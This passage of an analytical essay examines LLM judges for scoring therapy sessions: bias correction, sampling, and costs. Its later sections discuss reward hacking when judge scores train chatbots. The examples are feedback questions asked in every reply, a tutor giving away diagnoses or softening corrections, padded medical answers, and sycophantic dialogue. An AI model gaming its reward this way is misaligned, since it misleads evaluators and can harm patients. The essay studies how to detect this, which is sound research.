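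Scoring more sessions with the model would help only a little. At a correlation of 0.75, 30 expert ratings combined with unlimited model scores would be as precise as 69 expert ratings alone, up from 61. Error in the expert ratings also limits the gain. If one expert's reliability is 0.42, as it was for Roth and colleagues' tutors on the CTS-R, even a perfect model would make 30 ratings no more precise than about 52.

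Dorner and colleagues prove a related limit for right-or-wrong scores. When the judge is no better at the task than the model it judges, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert ratings needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions were rare and appeared only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. The proof does not cover human therapists, but it matters to a company that wants one language model to check another of similar ability. The mathematics applies equally to crowdworkers and language models because it uses only the scores.

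### Thirty expert-rated sessions in a real trial

Pillai and colleagues used prediction-powered inference on their recordings of therapy for psychosis. As in the invented example, they had 30 expert-rated sessions and 288 unrated ones, and they estimated the share of the instrument's 60 items that the therapists met.

For the Qwen model in the configuration the team adopted, the correction was −0.01, or less than one item per session. For Gemma4-26B, it was between about −0.24 and −0.28 when the model gave its scores before its evidence. A correction of −0.28 means the model's scores were too high by nearly 17 items per session. Asking for the evidence first reduced the correction to about −0.15, and adding a round of criticism and revision brought it to between −0.08 and −0.12.

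Without expert ratings, a clinic using Gemma4-26B could have concluded that its therapists were doing far better than they were. The correction makes the average usable if the 30 sessions are representative.

The spread of the differences between a model's scores and the experts' is a better guide to the model's value than their average. Pillai and colleagues treat a small correction as a sign that a model reasons like the experts, but a correction can also be small because mistakes cancel out in the average. The adopted Qwen configuration made many mistakes (kappa = 0.46), but it wrongly credited therapists about as often as it wrongly denied them credit. A model that scored every session exactly 0.28 too high would need a large correction and would still be far more useful.

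The way the team arrived at −0.01 is also a problem. They chose the configuration partly because its bias on the 30 expert-rated sessions was close to zero, then used the same sessions to measure and correct that bias. Choosing the model this way breaks the assumption in Angelopoulos and colleagues' method that the model is independent of the expert-rated data.

Suppose ten configurations in the invented example all score sessions 0.03 too high. An estimate of each one's bias from 30 sessions will be off by about 0.015 in either direction. If those errors are independent, the configuration that looks best will typically seem to score only about 0.01 too high. A project that picks it and corrects by 0.01 will report an average that is 0.02 too high, and its margin of error will not account for the selection. The effect is smaller when configurations tend to make the same mistakes on the same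 sessions, as those tested by Pillai and colleagues probably did. Pillai and colleagues acknowledge that the selection calls for caution. Their figure of −0.01 may be close to the truth, but confirming it would require a fresh set of expert ratings.

Arawjo recommends tuning the model on separate sessions, and counts even looking at the disagreements and adjusting the prompt as tuning. A project with only 30 expert ratings could use 15 for tuning and 15 for measuring the model's error, but that leaves few for either. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a method that uses the ratings more efficiently when the model is trained on them. The project divides the ratings into, say, five groups, trains on four, measures the error on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been held out once. In the paper's tests, this gave narrower and more stable intervals than splitting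 the data once. The method suits an automatic procedure better than a person rewriting a prompt, because the person would remember ratings from earlier rounds that should now be held out.

The 318 sessions also came from only 45 patients, and the standard formula treats them as independent. If the model's scores for one patient are wrong in the same way each week, eight of that patient's sessions provide much less information than eight sessions with different patients. The real margin of error is then wider than the one the formula gives.

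### One therapist's score

Correcting an average does not correct the individual scores behind it. In the invented example, the model's score for a single session still has a typical error of about 0.08 after rescaling. If a session's corrected score is 0.73, an expert could plausibly give it anything from 0.57 to 0.88. If the pass mark is 0.60 and a therapist's corrected score is 0.64, there is nearly a one in three chance that the expert would have failed the session.

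In Sunkavalli's study of essay scoring, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the strictest models, wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction when the pass mark was 600. Subtracting the model's average error, measured on 100 essays, cut the wrongful failures to 10% but caused another 16% to pass wrongly, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the 12 models should make such decisions unassisted, even after correction. Pillai and colleagues likewise rule out using their system on its own to decide about a clinician's competence or employment.

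Averaging ten sessions by the same therapist would reduce random error but not a bias specific to that therapist. If the model scores therapists who speak in half-sentences too low, it will do so in all ten sessions.

### Comparing two groups

A correction that is right on average for a set of sessions can still be wrong for every group within it. In Kiuchi and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5's overall scores were 1.5 points too high on average, but 2.2 too high for the AI counsellor with the minimal prompt and 0.9 too high for the one with the structured prompt. Even after subtracting 1.5 from every score, the model's scores would still be higher for the version that the experts thought worse. Kiuchi and colleagues conclude that "a single leniency parameter" does not account for the models' errors.

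The overall average can also hide larger differences for individual counsellors. In *PsychAgent* (2026), a Gemini model's scores for AI counsellors differed from one human rater's by an average of −0.02 overall, but by −0.17 for one counsellor, TheraMind.

The remedy is to correct each group separately. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) does this for many overlapping groups at once, in a setting where the model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its correction for judges whose accuracy differs between parts of the data. But every group needs enough expert ratings. Dividing 30 ratings among six clinics leaves five each, and in the invented example a correction based on five sessions has a standard error of about 0.036, which is more than half the bias it is meant to remove.

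### Sessions unlike the sample

Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method assumes that the expert-rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. Their extensions allow for some differences between the two, but require knowing how the new sessions differ. A correction estimated from individual therapy for depression may be wrong for group sessions, or for a new clinic whose therapists have less training.

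This can happen even when the model has not changed. Suppose a model passes 90% of the sessions that experts would pass and fails 70% of those they would fail. At the original clinics, experts would pass 60% of sessions and the model passes 66%, so the correction subtracts six percentage points. At a new clinic where experts would pass only 30%, the model passes 48%. Subtracting six gives 42%, which is still 12 points too high.

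*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares prediction-powered inference with a correction that uses the two accuracy rates directly:

expert pass rate = (model's pass rate − share of bad sessions it passes) / (share of good sessions it passes − share of bad sessions it passes)

For the new clinic this is (0.48 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.30, which is correct. The method still fails if the model is more error-prone at the new clinic than at the old ones. It can also be imprecise, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reports that it beats using the human ratings alone only for some combinations of accuracy and pass rate.

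There is good reason to expect the accuracy to change too. Sunkavalli found that the models' severity on the Brazilian essays differed from their severity on American ones by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. The two sets differed in language, topic and scale, so it is hard to tell which difference was responsible. But asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones on the same Brazilian essays changed some models' severity by nearly as much.

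### How many expert ratings to buy

Arawjo recommends at least 30 expert ratings for each group being compared, and treats 15 as the minimum. Sunkavalli suggests 30 to 100. The right number depends on how precise the answer must be. The table uses the plain correction, the figures from the invented example and the earlier cost of $120 per expert rating (an hour and a half at $80 an hour).

| Sessions rated by experts | Cost of expert ratings | Margin of error, experts alone | Margin of error, with the model |
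|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $1,800 | ±0.061 | ±0.042 |
| 30 | $3,600 | ±0.043 | ±0.031 |
| 60 | $7,200 | ±0.030 | ±0.024 |
| 100 | $12,000 | ±0.024 | ±0.021 |

A programme that only wants to know whether its average is above 0.60 could stop at 30 expert ratings, since the whole range of 0.64 ± 0.031 is above 0.60. Detecting an improvement of 0.02 from one year to the next would require more than 100 ratings in each year. The model also contributes less as the number of expert ratings grows.

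The model saves money only if it costs less than getting the same precision from more expert ratings. Scoring 318 sessions at roughly $4.60 each, including the time to check the transcripts, costs about $1,500. At a correlation of 0.75, the weighted correction adds as much precision as 31 more expert ratings, which would cost $3,720. At 0.50, it adds only as much as nine more, which would cost $1,080, so paying experts to rate nine more sessions would be cheaper. This changes if the clinic wants a score for every session anyway, for example to give therapists feedback.

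### Which sessions the experts should score

The sample has to be random, even though a supervisor with limited time will be tempted to send the experts the sessions that the model scored lowest, which seem most in need of attention. Some of those sessions have low scores only because the model made a mistake, and the experts will rate them higher. With a correlation of 0.50 in the invented example, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 0.52 from the model and 0.53 from the experts. The model's scores would appear slightly too low, and the corrected average for all sessions would be 0.71 instead of 0.64.

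A clinic can still have experts rate worrying sessions, as long as it keeps those ratings out of the correction. It can also group the sessions by site, therapist or stage of treatment and sample at random within each group, so that every group is represented. If it samples a larger share of one group than of another, it has to weight the results to account for the difference.

Sampling sessions from many therapists is usually better than sampling several sessions from each of a few. Suppose the 30 sessions come from six therapists, five each, and the model's errors on two sessions by the same therapist correlate at 0.3. By the usual formula for grouped samples, the 30 sessions provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. Rating one session from each of 30 therapists would avoid this loss and take the experts no longer.

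Arawjo advises researchers comparing two AI counsellors with the same simulated clients to choose clients at random and have experts rate both counsellors' sessions with each one. The experts should not see the model's scores before rating the sessions, or their ratings may drift towards those scores and make the model look more accurate than it is.

### When to recheck

Each new version of the model needs a new correction. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score changed in every pair. The largest change was from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, where scores fell by 133 points out of 1,000. A school that switched between them would have seen a false decline in its pupils' writing. Correcting the scores using the new version's error on 100 human-scored essays removed this decline to within about 13 points. The provider also withdrew one of the 12 models from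 the study's account before the work was finished.

Detecting such a change takes no new expert time. The project keeps a fixed set of sessions, has the new version score them, and compares the results with the old version's scores. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

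Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that a judge gave inflated scores when most of the examples in its prompt were positive, but mostly negative examples did not lower its scores. The paper recommends balancing the examples, averaging scores over at least four different selections of examples, and checking the judge against people on each new kind of data.

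Experts have to keep rating a few recent sessions, because a fixed set of old ones can't show whether new sessions are different. When the cheap raters are human, this also helps to catch drift. Rating five random sessions a month would cost $600. In the invented example, the average difference for one month would have a margin of error of about ±0.07, too wide to detect anything but a large change. Over six months the margin would narrow to about ±0.03, so a clinic that took on a group of new therapists in January might not know until June whether its correction still held.

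## Whether agreement with experts is enough when the score trains an AI system

Training an AI system on session scores changes how it conducts later sessions. In reinforcement learning, the system produces many sessions, a judge scores them, and training makes whatever happened in the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge gives credit for something that doesn't help patients, the system will do more of it. A judge that agrees well with experts on ordinary sessions can therefore disagree with them on the sessions that training produces.

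Suppose a judge gives credit on the CTRS feedback item whenever the therapist asks, "Does that make sense?" Human therapists who ask this usually respond to the answer, so the judge's scores match the experts'. A chatbot trained on these scores may learn to ask the question in every reply and ignore the answers, which would raise the judge's scores but lower an expert's.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the judge's score into parts:

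judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in the scores slows training but tends to cancel out over thousands of sessions. A constant bias does no harm if the training only compares sessions with one another, so the leniency that makes many models poor scorers matters much less here. Biases are harmful when they depend on something the system can change, such as how often it asks for feedback. In reward hacking, or over-optimisation, the judge's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues in which training on a learned reward beyond a certain point lowered the score from a more trusted reward.

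### A chatbot trained on CTRS scores

*TherapyGym* tested this kind of training on therapy. Its researchers had seven language models play the therapist and another play patients with detailed CBT case histories, producing 116 conversations of ten messages each. Two CBT practitioners, both coauthors of the paper, gave 993 ratings. They scored the 11 CTRS skills and marked four kinds of safety failure: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse, or serious difficulty in functioning. The judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the CTRS descriptions and examples of each skill. Its ratings correlated with the practitioners' at 0.56 on average, ranging from 0.30 for agenda to 0.67 for collaboration and strategy.

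The reward used nine of the skills:

reward = sum of the nine skill scores, each divided by 6 − 0.1 × number of safety failures

By this formula, a conversation with a 3 on every skill and one safety failure would get 4.5 − 0.1 = 4.4, and one extra point on any skill (0.17) would outweigh ignoring a suicidal patient. The training probably used the average of the skills instead of the sum, because the paper calls the reward a weighted average and reports that doubling the penalty often made the reward negative early on, which would rarely happen with a sum. With an average, the same conversation gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and one failure lowers the reward as much as losing about five points on the skills.

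The trained system was Qwen3-4B, a small model. It held four conversations with each simulated patient, and training made it more likely to talk as it had in the higher-scoring ones. The run used 17,920 conversations and cost about $700, including $576 for the judge. At ten minutes per conversation and $80 an hour, having an expert rate them all would take about 3,000 hours and cost about $240,000.

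### What the practitioners found

The two practitioners then rated 20 conversations from the untrained model and 20 from the trained one, without knowing which was which. The judge scored the same conversations. Skill scores run from 0 to 1, and the last row gives the average rate of the four safety failures.

| Measure | Judge, untrained | Judge, trained | Practitioners, untrained | Practitioners, trained |
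|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Collaboration | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Understanding | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Homework | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Average of nine skills | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Safety failures | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The practitioners' average of 0.57 is about 3.4 out of 6 per skill. A human therapist needs an average of about 3.6 per item to reach the Beck programme's pass mark of 40, but ten typed messages are hardly comparable to a full session.

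The averages match closely because differences between the judge's and the practitioners' scores cancel out. On feedback, the judge's score rose by 0.62 and the practitioners' by 0.44, as one would expect if the system had partly learned to raise the judge's score. On homework, the judge's score rose by only 0.17, while the practitioners' rose by 0.35.

The safety result is more worrying. On the original 116 conversations, the judge was stricter than the practitioners, flagging 129 failures to their 71. On the 20 conversations with the trained system, it was more lenient, flagging about 10 failures out of a possible 80 while the practitioners flagged about 16. A difference of six could be chance, but reward hacking would also produce a difference in this direction, because training removes the failures that the judge flags and leaves the others.

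The researchers also trained a version without the safety penalty. By the judge's scores, its CBT skills rose to 0.53, but its failure rate was 0.43, slightly higher than before training. Better CBT scores did not make the conversations safer, so the reward needed a separate term for safety.

### Leaving out the skills that experts disagree on

The reward left out guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques because the two practitioners agreed too little about them. This was reasonable, because a judge's score for a skill may be mostly noise if experts can't agree on how to score it. But both skills are central to CBT. The training rewarded the chatbot for setting an agenda and assigning homework, and did not directly reward it for asking questions that lead a patient to see a problem differently.

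The choice of skills also rested on only 23 conversations that both practitioners had rated. For guided discovery, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.23, with a margin of error of ±0.45. The practitioners' rank correlation on it was 0.54, higher than for understanding (0.43) or interpersonal effectiveness (0.42), both of which stayed in the reward. This training depends on which conversations score higher than others, and rank correlation ignores differences in strictness, so it is arguably the better guide, and by that standard guided discovery should have stayed in.

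The two skills omitted from the reward seem to have improved anyway. In a separate comparison, the judge's score for guided discovery rose from 0.11 to 0.75 and its score for techniques from 0.07 to 0.63, larger gains than for any rewarded skill. Perhaps a chatbot that learns to collaborate and focus on key thoughts also learns to ask good questions. However, the practitioners' published ratings of the trained system cover only the nine rewarded skills, so the evidence for the other two comes from the judge. Those scores could reflect a halo effect, and guided discovery was among the skills that Pillai and colleagues' model judged least well.

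When raters disagree about a skill, adding raters would be better than dropping the skill. If one practitioner's ratings of guided discovery have a reliability of roughly 0.23, the average of six practitioners' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.64. Using six raters would be too expensive for thousands of training conversations but feasible for a few dozen test conversations.

### Other checks on the gain

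Further tests support the improvement. Two models that were not used in training also scored the system higher after training. The average score from o3-mini rose from 0.44 to 0.76, and the average from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0.31 to 0.79. An outside clinician blindly rated ten conversations from before training and ten from after, which averaged 0.19 and 0.69 respectively. The gains also persisted with two patient simulators that were not used in training.

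The researchers then tried to inflate the judge's scores in 320 conversations. They more than tripled the number of CBT terms in the therapist's replies, but the average score fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228. Making the replies longer had much the same effect on the score. These tests rule out two obvious ways to raise the score, but an AI system trained on it can still find others that no researcher thought to test.

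Although the systems' identities were hidden, the outside clinician could often have guessed them, because the untrained chatbot almost never set an agenda or homework. The clinician also gave nearly the same score to every conversation within each group, unless the reported standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.036 (less than one point and about two points out of 54) are really standard errors.

The starting score was also low. The untrained chatbot had been given little instruction beyond being a professional CBT therapist, colloquial and concise. When the researchers used an automatic search to improve the instructions, without training the model, the judge's score rose from 0.23 to 0.49, compared with 0.59 after reinforcement learning. Better instructions alone therefore produced almost three-quarters of the gain from reinforcement learning. The result is less impressive for this reason,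 but also less suspicious, since human trainees also set more agendas once they know that they are rated on it.

### Training a counsellor not to confront

Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, studied a narrower skill from motivational interviewing. When a client argues against changing, the counsellor should accept the client's position without arguing back or dropping the subject. The judge rated replies on two scales from 0 to 3, both based on the MITI, one for keeping the goal in view and one for respecting the client's position.

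Chen and colleagues trained three small models on pairs of replies in which the worse one was confrontational. A model from another family compared replies from before and after training. All three models became worse at staying focused on the goal, and only two became more respectful of the client's position. Instructions alone made replies more respectful without weakening their focus on the goal.

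This could have happened even if the judge rated every reply correctly, because the training penalised one fault but not the opposite one. The loss was small, though. The trained and untrained models were indistinguishable on the 0-to-3 scales and differed only in side-by-side comparisons.

A developer can also keep the instrument out of the reward, as Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) did in *MIThinker*. They trained a small model to write out a counsellor's reasoning, which a larger model then used to reply. They rewarded the reasoning for its format, coherence, and match with reasoning reconstructed from real counsellors' replies, and used MITI measures only for testing. With one of the larger models, reinforcement learning reduced the share of complex reflections from 76% to 67%, closer to good human counsellors' 51%. A reward based on that percentage would probably have raised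 it. Experts rated the resulting sessions about as highly as those of a much slower system.

### When the judge's score rises and quality falls

The clearest failures so far come from written answers to medical questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model with two different judges that checked answers against a list of criteria, and compared the judges' decisions with those of a panel of three frontier models. Before training, the weaker judge agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria. During training, the share of its newly awarded credits that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. For the stronger judge, which agreed with the panel on 92% of the criteria, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

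Answer quality declined even with the better judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers for 86% of questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78% when it did not. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded an answer for including something, so the trained model included more. Its answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

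The practitioners in *TherapyGym* used the same CTRS as the judge, so their ratings are good evidence that the system did not simply exploit flaws in the judge, but much weaker evidence that it did not exploit flaws in the CTRS itself. Testing for that would require asking the practitioners to put the form aside and say which conversation they would want a patient to have.

Training a model on a sum of separate scores can also make its answers worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a model's score on the kind of checklist it was trained on from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text. When scores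 are summed, a model can make up for missing the decision that matters by earning easy points elsewhere. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit only if every criterion in a group was met, the model recovered about a third of the loss.

*TherapyGym*'s reward also combines separate scores, so a warm, well-organised conversation could outscore a clumsier one that uncovers the patient's main fear. But the damage is not inevitable, since judges in the same study who worked without a checklist preferred the trained models' writing and everyday dialogue to the untrained model's.

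Language models did the judging in both medical studies, even where physicians had written the criteria. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) also used human raters in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*. They trained a small model to predict the next line of an everyday conversation, and a judge scored how well each prediction matched the meaning and information of the real line. They considered scoring intention and style too, but dropped both because agreement with human raters was poor. The judge's scores rose throughout training. But when two people chose blind between the model's line and the real one, they picked the untrained model's line 36.5% of the time and never picked the trained model's.

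The trained model had become wordy and sycophantic, which a reliable score for style might have prevented. This suggests that leaving out criteria that are hard to score may make the trained model worse, but the judge was a very small model and the raters were not experts in anything comparable to therapy.

Gandhi and colleagues got much better results by training the model on what people had really said, and its lines then won 47% of the comparisons. In *TherapyGym*, by contrast, training on transcripts of human CBT therapists lowered the judge's score from 0.23 to 0.15. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025) also reports that models trained only to imitate examples did worst on a measure of fidelity to another therapy. Imitation may produce worse therapists, or the judge's scores may be too low for the way human therapists talk. Expert ratings of *TherapyGym*'s imitation model would help show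 which explanation is right.

### Tutoring and negotiation

Similar problems have arisen in tutoring. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) first used a general reward for educational quality to train a tutor for groups of medical students. When the reward emphasised reaching the right diagnosis, the tutor learned to give the diagnosis away. It also sometimes softened or avoided corrections when a student suggested something dangerous, which kept the conversation pleasant. The final reward therefore included a safety veto that good teaching scores could not outweigh.

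In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained chess tutors by rewarding them for how much a simulated student's move improved after their advice, instead of using a rubric. When GPT-5.4 played the student, competitive players found 72% of the trained tutor's responses free of misleading errors, compared with 76% for the untrained tutor. That difference is three ratings out of 74, so it may be chance. The players also rated the trained tutor's advice as less suited to the student (2.42 against 2.80 out of 5), though slightly better as teaching.

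A tutor trained with a simulator based on real players' games did much better, at 90% and 3.93. Its reward also included separate terms for teaching style and for describing the board correctly, so the simulator may not explain all of the improvement. In therapy, a simulated patient that accepts advice too readily could reward a therapist for giving it badly.

For negotiation, *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) checked its training judge against a newer language model on 100 dialogues, which leaves open whether an experienced negotiator would agree with either. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids this problem by rewarding the agent for its economic results, but a therapy session does not end with a comparable number.

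### Two readings of the evidence

On the optimistic reading, a moderately accurate judge is good enough if experts check the result. Suppose the judge's scores correlate at 0.56 with true quality, both are normally distributed, and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of every four conversations. The chosen conversation will on average be 0.58 standard deviations better than a random one, compared with 1.03 for a perfect judge. That is more than half the possible gain, and repeating the process adds to it. *TherapyGym* fits this reading, since the practitioners confirmed nearly all the improvement that the judge measured. No counselling experiment seems to have found yet that the judge's scores rose while blinded experts' ratings fell.

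Training a chatbot on the score may shift its effort towards what is easy to score. An agenda and a homework task are easy to find in a transcript, but it is harder to see that the chatbot missed a patient's fear. A patient whose brother has just died would probably be better off without an agenda or homework, yet the chatbot would be rewarded for both. The correlation of 0.56 comes from conversations with chatbots that were not trained on the score, so it may not hold after training.

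Both readings could be right at different stages of training. The model in *TherapyGym* trained on 17,920 conversations and the one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* on about 154,000 answers, so training in *TherapyGym* may have stopped before any decline. With Mahmoud and colleagues' weaker judge, the score on an outside medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the training judge's own score did not show that training should stop.

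Expert ratings at several points during training would help show which of the two readings is right. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias can shift a judge's scores up or down but cannot make them rise while a better judge's scores fall. If the experts' ratings levelled off while the judge's kept climbing, that would strongly support the pessimistic reading. Rating 20 conversations at each of five points would take an expert about 17 hours and cost about $1,300, roughly twice the cost of *TherapyGym*'s whole training run.

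Experts could also compare pairs of these same conversations and say which they prefer before seeing the CTRS. Their choices would show whether the system had improved only at what the form measures. Researchers could calculate the correlation between the judge's and experts' scores for the trained system's conversations alone. If it had fallen from 0.56 to 0.20, further training on that judge would be a poor use of money, even though the average scores still matched.

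A harder test would use simulated patients for whom the right response loses points, such as the bereaved patient. If the trained chatbot still sets them homework and experts object, it has learned to score well at the patient's expense. Simulated patients cannot show whether the training helps anyone recover, and expert ratings predict recovery only weakly even for human therapists. Finding out would take a trial in which real patients talked to the trained and untrained versions and reported their symptoms afterwards.
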